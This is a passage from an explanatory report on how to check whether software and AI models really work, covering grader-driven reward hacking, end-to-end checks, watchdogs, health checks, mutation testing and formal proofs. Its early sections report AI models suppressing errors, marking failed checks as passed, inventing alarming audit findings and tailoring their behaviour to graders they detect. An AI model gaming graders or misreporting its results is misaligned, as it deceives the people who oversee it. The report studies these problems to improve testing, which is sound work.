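A direct test would give the same programming tasks to one model before and after training on feedback, and count the errors its code suppresses. Parris leaves this comparison to future work. The o3 experiments are indirectly relevant because one of the three style choices they tested was whether code should catch errors or stop at the first one. Averaged over the three choices, the model's style followed its beliefs about the grader more closely as training went on. That makes the proposed mechanism plausible, but the researchers invented the grader's preferences, so the result isn't evidence that real graders reward hidden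 failures.

In a side experiment, Parris asked a language model to apply the same checks to three files from a private system. Of the 22 checks that the scanner had marked as failed, the model marked 17 as passed. Parris sees this as the same tendency to conceal failure in a reviewer. But no person judged which was right, so some of the scanner's findings may have been false alarms.

### Would better tests be enough?

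One way to stop a shortcut from spreading is to write tests that it can't pass, and the toy calculation shows how good those tests would have to be. Suppose the grader catches a share *c* of shortcut attempts and gives them zero. The shortcut then passes at the rate 1 − *c*, and it spreads only if that rate is higher than the honest success rate *h*. With honest success at 10%, the odds of a shortcut halve in every round if the grader catches 95% of shortcuts, and double if it catches 80%.

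On a harder task, where honest attempts succeed 1% of the time, the same grader still catches 95% of cheating attempts but lets the odds of cheating grow fivefold each round. It would have to catch more than 99% to stop cheating from spreading. Graders therefore need to be strictest on the tasks that models can barely do, where good tests are often hardest to write.

Penalties can help. If a pass earns one point and a caught shortcut loses one, the average reward for a shortcut is (1 − *c*) − *c*, where *c* is the fraction of shortcuts the grader catches. This falls below the honest average of 0.1 once the grader catches more than 45%. But a shortcut that always escapes detection keeps its full advantage and can become more common as the others become rarer.

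Developers have reduced reward hacking by changing the reward. The equations in the *Beam Model Technical Report* accurately predicted how changes to the reward function would suppress misbehavior. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, needed several attempts when they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other AI models for hidden behaviors planted in those models' instructions. When the reward depended on how concerning the findings were, the auditor learned to invent alarming ones. A pass-or-fail reward for models with a planted behavior led it to state conclusions it hadn't established.

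A third design, in which a judge compared two investigations of the same target and chose the better one, held up better. The researchers also had to include targets with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. With such targets making up half of the training, the small model scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, where the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0.

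Stricter tests have not been shown to change a model's reasons for passing. If training punishes a reward-seeking model for a shortcut, the model may learn only that this grader catches this shortcut. Højmark and colleagues cite a study that gives some early support for this concern. In that study, training against deception carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

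Tests of motive have the same weakness. Some models recognized the choice between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. In one case, the model explained that graders would reward this. Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because a model can take its grader into account without mentioning it. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled attempts, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

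A model's reasons matter most when nobody checks its work or the check is faulty. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in only 9% of attempts when it believed that graders rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only in that condition would have found it mostly honest.

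## How can a check test the function itself, and at what cost?

A function check examines the result that a system's users need, which exit-code, schema and heartbeat checks do not. It usually costs more to build and run, and it can do damage if software automatically acts on its output.

### Confirming the result at the end points

The classic argument for testing the function itself comes from computer networking. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) consider how to copy a file from computer A to computer B without damage. A's disk may return wrong data, either machine's software or memory may corrupt the file, the network may lose part of it, and either machine may crash midway. A more reliable network removes only one of these threats.

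Their solution is to check the copy after it arrives. The program on B reads the file back from its own disk, calculates a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and sends it to A. If this checksum differs from the original file's, A restarts the transfer. This catches damage from any step, including steps that nobody thought to protect.

The *end-to-end argument* generalizes this. Only the applications at the two ends have the information needed to carry out a function such as careful file transfer completely and correctly, so checks along the way can't replace a check at the end.

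A network at M.I.T. used a checksum on each hop between gateways, the computers that joined its parts, and programmers assumed that this protected their files. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and one gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. These swaps damaged some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

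Checks along the way can still save time. Suppose a network loses one message in 100. A file of 100 messages arrives whole only 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 messages about once in 23,000 attempts. Resending each lost message is much faster than resending the whole file. The final comparison is still necessary. For the same reason, it makes sense to validate a file's form before starting a slow test of its contents.

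The paper cautions, in a passage reprinted by UT Austin (2025), that its argument is a guideline and that users must identify the end points carefully. For a backup, the end point is a restored database that answers queries, not a file in storage.

### Requests with a known answer

A *synthetic transaction* is a test request that a monitor sends through a system as a user would, and whose correct answer is known in advance. For ZooKeeper, a monitor could write a new value to a test record every ten seconds and read it back. During the outage in which the leader kept sending pings, this write would have hung like everyone else's. At FirstEnergy, a monitor could have simulated a line failure that should trigger an alarm marked as a test. If that alarm had not appeared, operators could have told that the alarm program had stalled, rather than that the grid was quiet.

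The value has to change each time, or an old stored answer could pass. The system must recognize test requests at some point, so that a warehouse doesn't ship a test order, but the earlier it treats them differently, the less of the real path they test.

A synthetic transaction also tests only the path it takes through the system. A test write to one ZooKeeper record can succeed while another function, such as deleting old records, has stopped working.

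### Signals from the work itself

The program that does the work can also confirm that it was done. Saltzer and colleagues describe how the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed each message it delivered. This was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Only the receiving application could confirm that, by sending a reply once it had acted.

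A *progress signal* applies this idea to monitoring. The program updates a counter or timestamp only after it finishes a piece of work. In ZooKeeper, the thread that saves changes could publish the number of the last change it saved. If requests are waiting and that number hasn't changed for ten seconds, the server is probably stuck. If no requests are waiting, an unchanged number may just mean the server is idle, so the monitor also needs the queue length.

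Progress signals add little overhead and cover all the real work that the counter records. They give no evidence during quiet periods, but a synthetic transaction can fill that gap. They also don't show whether the work is right, since a thread that saves the wrong values advances the counter just as fast.

### Freshness and volume

A job can produce nothing without raising an error. A *freshness test* measures the age of the newest result, and a *volume test* measures how much output there is. Both can run on a separate machine, so they still work if the job never starts or its failure notice gets lost. GitLab, whose failure emails never arrived in 2017, now has alerts for missing backups.

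The timing of a freshness test matters. The October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud service began with one whose result had gone out of date, as AWS explains. One program regularly made new plans, or lists of network addresses, for the database service DynamoDB. Three copies of another program applied the plans, each checking once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in use. The failure then unfolded in four steps:

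1. One copy passed the check and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second copy applied a much newer plan.
3. The delayed copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second copy's cleanup routine deleted the old plan as obsolete, which left DynamoDB's main address list empty.

The check was right when it ran. To close the gap, the program would have to compare the plans again at the moment of writing, in a single step that no other program could interrupt.

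### Restoring a backup

A restore test is an end-to-end check of a backup. GitLab now runs a daily automated job that restores each of its application databases to a chosen moment on a new server and then runs queries on it. Every hour, another job picks a random disk of code repositories, restores its snapshot and looks for recent commits, so an intact copy that was a month old would fail.

GitLab's staff also rehearse disaster recovery four times a year. They measure how long each procedure takes and how much recent data it would lose, because a backup that takes a week to restore may be of little use.

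Even frequent restore tests cover only a sample. GitLab makes a full database backup every hour and tests a restore once a day, so it tests about one backup in 24. If it had 100 repository disks and one had bad snapshots, testing a randomly chosen disk each hour would miss the bad one for a day 79% of the time and for a week 18% of the time. The first test would reveal a fault that affected every disk.

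GitLab doesn't run automated restore tests on its object storage, which holds items such as uploads and software packages. It relies instead on the storage service's durability, saved older versions and a delay before deleted files disappear. These safeguards protect files that were correct when GitLab stored them, but they don't show that the files were correct or that staff could restore millions of them in a reasonable time.

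### Rules that must always hold

Some guarantees can be checked on live data without a test request. HDFS, for example, keeps several copies of each block of a file and should spread them over more than one rack of machines. This rule is an invariant, meaning it must hold whatever users do. According to Lou and colleagues, users once found all the copies of some blocks on a single rack, where one failure could have destroyed them. A program that regularly counted the racks holding each block would detect this.

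Many programs already contain simpler internal checks, but these rarely test such guarantees. In the same study of 109 silent failures, the faulty functions had some sanity checks in 51% of cases, but proper sanity checks could have caught only 9% of the failures. Most of the existing checks test a function's inputs when it starts, while a guarantee often concerns what happens long after the function has ended.

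A check that stops the program when it fails can also disrupt users. MongoDB's developers leave many invariant checks on in production, and after an upgrade some users had occasional crashes because one of these checks failed. The developers preferred to fix the underlying bugs rather than turn the checks off.

### Watchdogs that repeat the risky steps

It would take a great deal of work to write function checks by hand for every part of a large program. Lou and colleagues built OmegaGen, a tool that generates them from the program's own code. It works in five steps:

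1. OmegaGen finds code that runs continuously, such as a loop that waits for requests.
2. Within that code it finds risky operations, such as writing to a disk or network, taking a lock or waiting for another task. It skips sorting, arithmetic and other steps that give the same result everywhere, because developers can test those before release.
3. It builds a small program, called a watchdog, from the risky operations alone.
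4. It adds hooks to the main program that pass the current inputs of those operations to the watchdog.
5. The watchdog runs inside the same process, once a second in the experiments. It reports any operation that returns an error, takes more than four seconds or becomes much slower than usual.

OmegaGen's check for the code that blocked ZooKeeper's leader keeps only the write to the network connection. When the researchers reproduced the outage, the check reported the problem in 4.28 seconds.

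A watchdog that repeats real operations is dangerous unless it keeps its effects separate from the system it checks. OmegaGen copies the data it uses, sends file writes to a test file in the same folder, and by default replaces network messages with a simple ping. When the researchers turned these protections off, the watchdogs corrupted files and crashed some of the systems.

The table compares OmegaGen with other detectors on the 22 partial failures that the researchers reproduced.

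| Detector | Failures found, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Built-in heartbeats | 0 |
| Synthetic requests to internal functions | 3 |
| Monitoring of replies to clients | 7 |
| Monitoring of memory, disks and threads | 9 |
| Monitoring of logs and performance figures | 11 |
| The four kinds of monitoring and requests above, combined | 14 |
| OmegaGen's watchdogs | 20 |

The watchdogs took a median of 4.2 seconds to detect a failure. They identified the exact faulty instruction for 11 of the 20 failures. In one of those cases, a user had spent more than two days narrowing down the cause.

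The watchdogs missed two of the 22 failures, and log and performance monitoring caught both. In one of them, Yarn retried endlessly. OmegaGen had skipped the faulty step because that step mainly built a data structure, which OmegaGen didn't classify as risky.

OmegaGen's lead also depends on some manual work. Its default rules about which operations are risky accounted for 12 of the 20 detections, only one more than log and performance monitoring achieved. The other eight required system-specific rules, and the researchers added about ten of these for each system. They also wrote the competing detectors themselves, although they followed published designs and advice.

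The watchdogs reduced the number of requests the systems could handle by 5.0% to 6.6% and increased average response time by 9.3% to 12.2%. They raised no false alarms in 12 hours of moderate, fault-free use. Under heavy load or with minor faults, up to 1.2% of their checks were false alarms. A second, confirming test cut this to at most 0.07%, but a check that runs every second under those conditions all day would still raise up to about 60 false alarms.

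OmegaGen rarely detects silent errors. A watchdog that repeats a write can check that the write worked, but not whether the program wrote the right data.

### Turning old tests into checks of meaning

A check can detect a wrong result only if it specifies what the right one would be. Developers have already written much of this down in their tests, and two later tools use it.

The first, Oathkeeper, infers rules from past failures. When developers fix a bug, they often add a test that would have exposed it. Oathkeeper runs that test with and without the fix, records the order of events and looks for rules that hold only with the fix. It then discards any rule that another passing test breaks.

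One such test came from the ZooKeeper failure in which a temporary record remained after the program that created it had disconnected. With the fix, ZooKeeper always removes a session's temporary record after the session ends. Oathkeeper derived rules from runs with and without the fix, and these rules also caught a later failure in which a different bug left such records behind.

Lou and colleagues tested Oathkeeper on seven failures that appeared 9 to 34 months after the old ones, and it detected six. They had chosen new failures that broke guarantees related to the old failures, so six out of seven is too optimistic for failures in general. Oathkeeper reduced throughput by 1.27% on average. Between 4% and 12% of the activated rules were wrong, depending on the system.

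The second tool, T2C, reuses the test's own code. Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, in *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (2025), illustrate it with a ZooKeeper test for temporary records. In simplified form, the test is:

```
create temporary record "/stest"
disconnect
wait
confirm that "/stest" is gone
```

The test passes before release, but it tries only one record under controlled conditions. In production a rare timing bug left some temporary records in place, and none of them was called "/stest". The corresponding runtime checker would be:

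```
WHEN  session S has created temporary record P
      and session S has closed
CHECK that P is gone
```

T2C produces such a checker in four steps:

1. It starts from the line that confirms the result and works backward to find the code that line needs. It leaves out actions that change the system, such as creating a record, because real users will perform them.
2. It runs the test and records which operations came before the confirmation. These become the WHEN part. The test waited for a fixed time, but the checker depends on the session actually closing.
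3. It replaces specific values with symbols, so "/stest" becomes P. Where the test used the same value twice, the checker uses the same symbol.
4. It runs each checker on its own test and on other tests that pass, and discards the ones that raise an alarm.

T2C produced 672 checkers for four systems. To evaluate the checkers, the researchers randomly sampled silent failures from bug reports and managed to reproduce 20.

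| Method | Silent failures found, out of 20 | False alarms, by system | Average loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests run repeatedly in production | 1 | 2.6% to 68.9% | 2.4% |
| Relations between stored values, inferred from test runs | 3 | 4.7% to 22.8% | over 50% |
| Oathkeeper's rules | 5 | 3.9% to 17.9% | 1.8% |
| T2C's checkers | 15 | 0.6% to 3.2% | 4.0% |

The first row is close to a synthetic transaction, and its poor result shows that a fixed request may cover little. Removing the noisiest of those tests reduced false alarms to less than 2%, but it couldn't increase detection.

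T2C caught the HDFS bug with file lengths in encrypted areas by using an existing HDFS test as a runtime checker. The original test lacked encryption, but production used it, which let the checker expose the bug. Detection took about half a second. On average, the tests behind the successful checkers were 3.9 years older than the failures they caught.

T2C caught 15 of the 20 failures, but with so few failures, its true detection rate could be from about 50% to 90%. Oathkeeper found three of the five that T2C missed, so the two together found 18. T2C depends on good tests. When the researchers wrote a test for one of the missed guarantees, T2C turned it into a checker that caught the failure, although by then they knew what to test for.

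Even a small false-alarm rate can be a burden. T2C's 1.3% false-alarm rate for ZooKeeper meant 403 false alarms in half an hour, under heavy testing with network faults every ten seconds. Nearly all traced back to two tests, so operators could have removed most of them by switching off a few checkers.

### When a deep check does harm

A *shallow* health check tests only a program or its machine, while a *deep* one also tests the services the program depends on. A deep check can detect that a web server has lost its database, which may make the server useless to customers. But suppose 20 web servers share one database, and each server's health check queries it. If the database stops for 30 seconds, all 20 servers fail their checks at once, though nothing is wrong with any of them. A load balancer that removed every failing server would also block pages that don't need the database.

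Load balancers often have a safeguard against this. AWS's *Health checks for your target groups* explains that if every server fails the check, its load balancer *fails open*, ignoring the results and sending requests to all of them. A slow database can be worse than one that is down, because only some servers may fail the check, which doesn't trigger the safeguard. Suppose each of the 20 servers can handle a tenth of the traffic, twice its usual share. If 12 fail the check, the other eight each receive an eighth of the traffic, which is more than they can handle, and they begin to fail as well.

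Nolan calls this the "Laser of Death", because the load balancer concentrates traffic on whichever servers still pass. One remedy is to fail open earlier, once the share of healthy servers drops below a chosen level.

Amazon's advice on deep checks is mixed. AWS's *Failure management* recommends that load balancers use them, but only to test services that the program can't do without. Lumigo's *Amazon Builders Library in Focus 6 Implementing Health Checks*, which summarizes an Amazon article, explains that if a program uses a service only occasionally, a deep check without fail-open makes the whole program unavailable whenever that service is down. *Health Checks and Readiness* quotes the same article as saying that Amazon teams tend to keep load-balancer checks local and leave deeper checks to central systems, which can react more carefully.

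The October 2025 AWS outage supports this caution. A similar failure occurred inside EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, though AWS doesn't report that customers' servers left service because they all tested one database. EC2's management programs hold a lease on each physical server and must complete a check every few minutes to keep it. The check depended on DynamoDB, so when DynamoDB became unreachable, the checks failed and leases began to run out. Virtual machines already on those servers kept running normally, but a server without a lease couldn't accept new ones.

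DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 a.m., but so many leases needed renewal that the attempts timed out, which added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming requests and restarted some of the management programs. By 5:28 a.m., three hours after the database recovered, every server had a lease again.

Health checks caused more damage later that morning, when false alarms made the load-balancer checks alternate between passing and failing. This overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic move of traffic away from whole data-center zones. Failed checks also shut down machines that ran part of Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs, while EC2 still had trouble starting replacements. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove.

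The same outage also shows that a shallow test of another service can miss invalid data. AWS's customer support site gets account information from a separate system and was designed to bypass it if requests failed. That night, that system responded with invalid data, so the bypass didn't start and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

### Restart, routing and alerts

Restarting a program, sending its traffic elsewhere and alerting an engineer each help with a different kind of fault.

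| Action | When it helps | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the program | It is stuck and can't recover by itself | A progress signal from its own threads |
| Send traffic elsewhere | Other servers would do better | A local test, such as a small write to its own disk |
| Alert an engineer | Users aren't getting the result, and a person can help | A synthetic transaction, or a test of freshness or volume |

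Restarting 20 web servers doesn't repair their database, and it empties their caches, the stored copies of recent data, so they send the database more queries while it is recovering. Nolan describes this kind of automatic replacement as a "killer health check". Kubernetes therefore uses one probe to test whether a program needs a restart and another to test whether it can accept traffic. According to AWS's *About the health checks for your Auto Scaling group*, Amazon's replacement service checks only a machine's basic condition unless the owner also turns on the load balancer's checks.

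Even a trivial check can depend on the database by accident. Cloudsoft's *Consequences of bad health checks in AWS Application Load Balancer* describes a program whose threads were all waiting for a slow database. Its health check only had to confirm that the program was running, but the check waited in the same queue as customers' requests, so it answered late. Cloudsoft recommended giving the check its own threads. That prevents pointless restarts, but the check then passes while customers wait, as ZooKeeper's pings did. The program therefore needs a second check, used for alerts, that goes through the same queue as customers' requests.

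Alerts are the safest use for a deep check, because a person can see that 20 simultaneous failures have one cause. Running the check from one place also uses fewer resources. If 50 load balancers each test 200 servers every five seconds, they make 2,000 checks a second. If every check includes a query, the database has to answer 2,000 extra queries a second. A single monitor could test the database once every five seconds. Nolan reports that health checks sometimes use more than a tenth of a service's resources, and that adding servers doesn't reduce the load.

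### Choosing checks for the sales report

In the invented sales case, the company has four hours to find and correct an error, from the job at two until the order at six. It can remove the existing monitor, which looks for the job's process shortly after two. That monitor doesn't lead to any useful action, and a check at five for a finished report will also catch a job that never started.

The best addition is a synthetic transaction. The company could set up a forty-first, fictitious shop whose till automatically records one sale a day through the same route as the real tills. The amount would depend on the date, for example $3.14 on March 14, so that yesterday's report couldn't be mistaken for today's. The ordering program would ignore this shop.

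On the night after the database move, the report would have shown 0.00 for the test shop, and the check would have failed. On a public holiday, the forty real shops would show zero, but the test shop would still show its sale and the check would pass. So the check can distinguish a holiday from an empty database without a list of holidays.

The test shop can't reveal a fault in a real shop's figures, but the company can look for one using the card company's records. Suppose card payments are normally 70% to 90% of takings, and on one day they come to $170,000 out of $212,000, or 80%. If the average shop takes $5,300, four shops could be missing from the report and the share would rise only to 89%, which still passes. The company should therefore compare the figures shop by shop, with limits based on each shop's usual share of card payments.

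| When | Check | If it fails | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the job ends | Exit code | Run the job once more | A job that succeeds with wrong data |
| Right after | Schema, with one line per shop and the right date | Alert an engineer | Forty zeros |
| Right after | The test shop's sale | Alert an engineer | Faults in the real shops' figures |
| At five, from another machine | A finished report exists | Alert an engineer | Wrong figures |
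| At five | Card payments for each shop | Hold that shop's order and alert an engineer | Missing cash sales, or small errors |
| Every week | Two random shops' till records against the report | Correct the figures and find the cause | A fault in any of the other 38 shops |

The first two checks are weak, but they take almost no effort and can reveal a fault three hours before the card figures arrive. Each nightly check needs to run only once, because the report doesn't change after the job ends. The weekly comparison is slow to find faults. If one shop's cash sales are missing, checking two random shops a week has only about a 50% chance of finding the problem within 14 weeks.

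The company also has to decide what the ordering program should do when a check fails and nobody responds by six. If it holds every order, a false alarm could leave forty shops short of stock. It could instead repeat the order from the same day the previous week, which would be roughly right on most days and too large on a holiday.

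## How do you know that the check still works?

The checks that the sales company chose for its report are programs too, so they can also stop working. A check that sends an alert only when it finds a problem sends nothing when the system is healthy or when the check itself has broken.

### An alert that can never go off

Cloudflare's *Monitoring our monitoring* (2022) explains how easily this happens. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, monitors its servers with Prometheus, a program that collects measurements such as the number of requests that ended in an error. An alert rule is a query that Prometheus runs again and again. If the query returns a result, an alert goes out. The following rule is meant to detect servers that are sending errors to customers:

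```
rate(http_requests_total{status="500"}[2m]) > 0
```

A Prometheus alert rule might calculate the number of error responses per second over the last two minutes. If an engineer types `http_requests_totals`, with an extra "s", the rule is still valid but refers to a measurement that doesn't exist. Prometheus then returns an empty result and no error message, just as it does when no customer is getting errors. The rule also never triggers if its range is one minute and Prometheus collects measurements once a minute, because a rate needs at least two readings.

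An alert rule can also work for years and then stop working because the measurement it checks no longer exists. This happened a few times at Cloudflare, for example when engineers upgraded the program that measures the servers but did not update the alert rules to match. Prometheus lets engineers write tests for their rules, but those tests can keep passing because they run on made-up data that still includes the old measurement.

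Cloudflare therefore wrote a tool called pint, which runs each rule's query on a live Prometheus server. If the result is empty, pint checks whether every measurement in the query exists. It does this when someone proposes a rule and regularly afterward, so it can catch both the typo and the later renaming. Another check estimates how often a rule would trigger an alert, which helps engineers spot rules that are too sensitive.

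### Giving the check a bad case

The most direct way to test a check is to give it a known bad case and see whether the check rejects it. Kumar's *Schema-Aware Gates* describes a gate that would have failed this test. The gate was supposed to confirm that a disaster-recovery drill, in which staff destroy and rebuild a system, had succeeded, but it treated a missing recovery time in the drill's record as zero. It once received the record of a run that had only looked for configuration differences and had restored nothing. The gate passed the run with a recovery time of zero seconds, the fastest in the project's history.

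A backup check in the same project expected a different format from the one the backup program wrote, so it found nothing to check and reported success for thirteen days. Kumar recommends that every gate have a permanent test that feeds it bad input and fails unless the gate rejects that input.

The check also has to reject the file for the expected reason. The sales company could keep a test file with forty zeros, and card payments of $4,250 for each shop. If the check rejects the file because it shows no takings for a shop with card payments, the card comparison works. If the check rejects the file because it couldn't be opened, the comparison never ran, although the test seems to have succeeded. The company also needs a good file that the check must accept, since a check that rejects everything would pass the first test.

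Another useful test is to replace the system with a program that does nothing. Suppose the company swaps the sales job for a program that exits immediately with code zero. If yesterday's file is still in the folder, a check for a finished report will pass unless it looks at the date. In a test of this kind, an agent that returned only empty replies scored 38% on a set of airline tasks.

A check should also compare the number of items it examined with an expected number, as Jeon's repaired gate does. For the sales report, the expected number should come from the company's list of shops. If it came from the report itself, an empty report would pass.

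### Breaking the system on purpose

A test file shows that a check's logic works, but not that the check runs every night, reads live data and can alert an engineer. *Fault injection* tests all of this by causing a fault in the running system or a realistic copy. Once a month, the sales company could stop the fictitious test shop's till from recording its sale. An engineer should get an alert shortly after the job ends. If none arrives, the check, its schedule or the route for alerts has failed. No real order is at risk, because the ordering program ignores the test shop.

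Fault injection also gives an estimate of the false-pass rate, which can't be seen in normal operation. If a check misses 3 of 20 injected faults, the estimate is 15%. If it catches all of 30 injected faults, the rate is probably below 10% but not necessarily zero, because a check that misses 10% of faults would still catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time.

Injecting a fault shows only whether the check catches faults like that one. Engineers inject the faults they can think of, and they usually built the checks with the same faults in mind. Real incidents are a good source of others. Injection can also damage the system, so it makes sense to start with a copy or a small part of it and to have a quick way to undo the fault.

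### An alert that always fires

In 2017, GitLab's scheduler sent emails reporting the failed backups, but the receiving mail server rejected them. Testing only the backup check would not have revealed this.

Engineers can continuously test the route that alerts take by using an alert that always fires, often called a *dead man's switch*. A rule that is always true sends a message every few minutes along the same path as real alerts. A separate program receives these messages and contacts the staff by another route if they stop arriving. A program is better suited to this than a person, because few people notice when an email doesn't arrive. It should run on different machines from the alerting system, or one outage could stop both.

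At GitLab, a daily test message from the scheduler would have been rejected just as the failure notices were, and its absence would have exposed the problem before anyone needed a backup. But an alert that always fires can test only what it shares with the other alerts. At Cloudflare, it would have kept arriving while the rule with the extra "s" failed to fire.

### Changing the code to test its tests

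Programmers can systematically produce known-bad cases for software tests by using *mutation testing*. A tool makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the tests on every copy. If at least one test fails, the tests have *killed* that mutant. If all the tests pass, the mutant has survived, and the tests would probably miss a real mistake of that kind.

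Here is a simplified version of the sales company's card comparison, with one set of limits for every shop:

```
def shop_ok(takings, card):
    if takings == 0:
        return card == 0
    share = card / takings
    return 0.7 <= share <= 0.9
```

Suppose a programmer writes two tests, one checking that the function accepts a closed shop, `shop_ok(0, 0)`, and the other that it accepts a normal day, `shop_ok(1000, 800)`. Together the tests run every line of the function, so *line coverage*, the share of lines that the tests execute, is 100%. The table shows the results for six mutants.

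| Change to the function | Two original tests | A test that would kill the mutant |
|---|---|---|
| `takings == 0` becomes `takings != 0` | Killed | |
| `card / takings` becomes `card * takings` | Killed | |
| `return card == 0` becomes `return True` | Survives | `shop_ok(0, 500)` must be false |
| The lower limit, 0.7, disappears | Survives | `shop_ok(1000, 500)` must be false |
| The upper limit, 0.9, disappears | Survives | `shop_ok(1000, 990)` must be false |
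| `takings == 0` becomes `takings <= 0` | Survives | None |

*Exploring the Combination of Test Generation and Test Amplification for Regression Testing* (2026) defines the *mutation score* as the percentage of mutants that are killed. Here it is 2 in 6, or 33%, despite full coverage. The third mutant matters most, because it would accept a shop that reports no takings on a day when its customers paid $500 by card. The function is meant to catch this fault, but both tests miss it because they use good data.

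The last mutant behaves exactly like the original because the schema already rules out negative takings. No test can kill such a mutant, which is called *equivalent*. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) therefore removes equivalent mutants from the total, which raises the score here to 2 in 5, or 40%. Adding the three tests from the table raises it to 100% but leaves line coverage unchanged. In a large program, someone has to work out which surviving mutants are equivalent, because no tool can decide this in every case.

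A perfect score shows that the tests react to changes in the code, but the code itself could still be wrong. If the right upper limit were 0.95, all five tests would still pass, because none of them uses a share between 0.9 and 0.95. Mutation also can't reveal a missing rule, since there is no code for it to change.

### Does the score predict real bugs?

Mutants are artificial, so a test suite that kills many of them may still miss real bugs. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarizes early studies in which carefully selected mutants were a good indicator of whether tests would detect real faults, and a better one than coverage. But larger suites tend to kill more mutants and detect more real faults because they have more tests. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites work by Papadakis and colleagues, who found only weak correlations between the two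 after they controlled for the number of tests.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated this work with tests written by AI. Eleven language models wrote 101,123 tests for the buggy and repaired versions of 318 sections of Java code. The researchers counted a bug as detected if at least one test passed on the repaired version and failed on the buggy one.

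The number of tests made little difference this time. With all the models pooled, the correlation between mutation score and bug detection was at most about 0.5, so the score explained no more than about a quarter of the variation in detection. The correlations for coverage ranged from 0.19 to 0.48, and among suites by the same model they were typically below 0.2. Zhao and colleagues conclude that both measures can help compare models, provided the code the models see is free of bugs.

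Mutation testing needs tests that pass on the original program, so it doesn't apply when the code under test may already contain a bug. It would discard the tests that expose the bug. This is a serious gap, since developers often ask an AI model to test code that the model has just written.

Coverage alone is an even poorer guide when nearly every test suite has almost full coverage. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), coverage was close to 100% while mutation scores varied widely, and the correlation between the two was 0.11. Suites with more tests had somewhat lower mutation scores.

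The score also depends on which mutants are counted. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, one set of tests scored 26% when the total included mutants in code that the tests never ran, and 41% when it left them out. Scores from different projects can therefore be compared only if the projects count mutants in the same way.

Mutation testing can be useful even if the score is a rough measure, because each surviving mutant shows a specific gap in the tests. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analyzed almost 15 million mutants and found that developers who used the method wrote more tests and left fewer surviving mutants over time. It also examined past fixes for high-priority bugs and found evidence that mutants are linked to real faults, so a test written to kill a mutant has a fair chance of catching a real mistake.

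### What a proof settles

Tests and injected faults always cover only a sample of cases, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that the work found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

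The project began with existing *fuzz tests*, which run a library on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether anything crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these tests end normally on every input under 64 MB, without crashing, causing a memory error or violating an assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could not have covered them all.

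In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) puts the length of Claude's proofs at a billion lines. Nobody has to read them, because a far smaller program, the kernel of the proof system Rocq, checked every step. If the kernel is correct, the stated property follows from the stated model of the computer.

People still have to decide whether that model and that property are the ones they need. The model here is a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running under Linux on a RISC-V processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a similar proof for x86, a type of processor that is harder to model but much more widely used. A library compiled for x86 consists of different instructions, so a proof about its RISC-V version doesn't carry over automatically. Both projects proved properties of the compiled program,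 so their results don't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

The property is also narrow. The invented sales job ended normally on the night it wrote forty zeros, so such a proof could have held for it. The proof in effect extends a completion check from one run to every possible input, and it covers the target function only as far as the test program makes assertions about the result. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for its behavior, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

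Someone has to state any further property before anyone can prove it. Wayne (2026) makes the same point about another verification language in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of a queue that several threads share. Its developers have to choose between proving that it never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no thread can block the others. They also have to decide whether the proof should allow for the computer running out of memory.

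A proof checker will accept a proof of a property that is true but useless. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is at least zero, a function that always returns 0 satisfies it, and the checker accepts the proof, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

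They also measured how much such proofs establish in practice. Using an existing method, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 1,640 solutions to simple programming problems, and the checker accepted 99.1% of them. But 94.7% of the accepted solutions stated no condition on the result, so the checker had confirmed only lesser properties, such as that the program would finish. The method never asked for such a condition, so the mistake is to read "verified" as "correct". With the researchers' own method, every solution had to satisfy a separate specification. Even then, 11% of the verified solutions in one set of problems and 15% in another failed hidden tests.

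A formal description of a program can be wrong too. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which Claude had to write one for Etcd, a data store. Claude essentially produced the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd uses, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd itself. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

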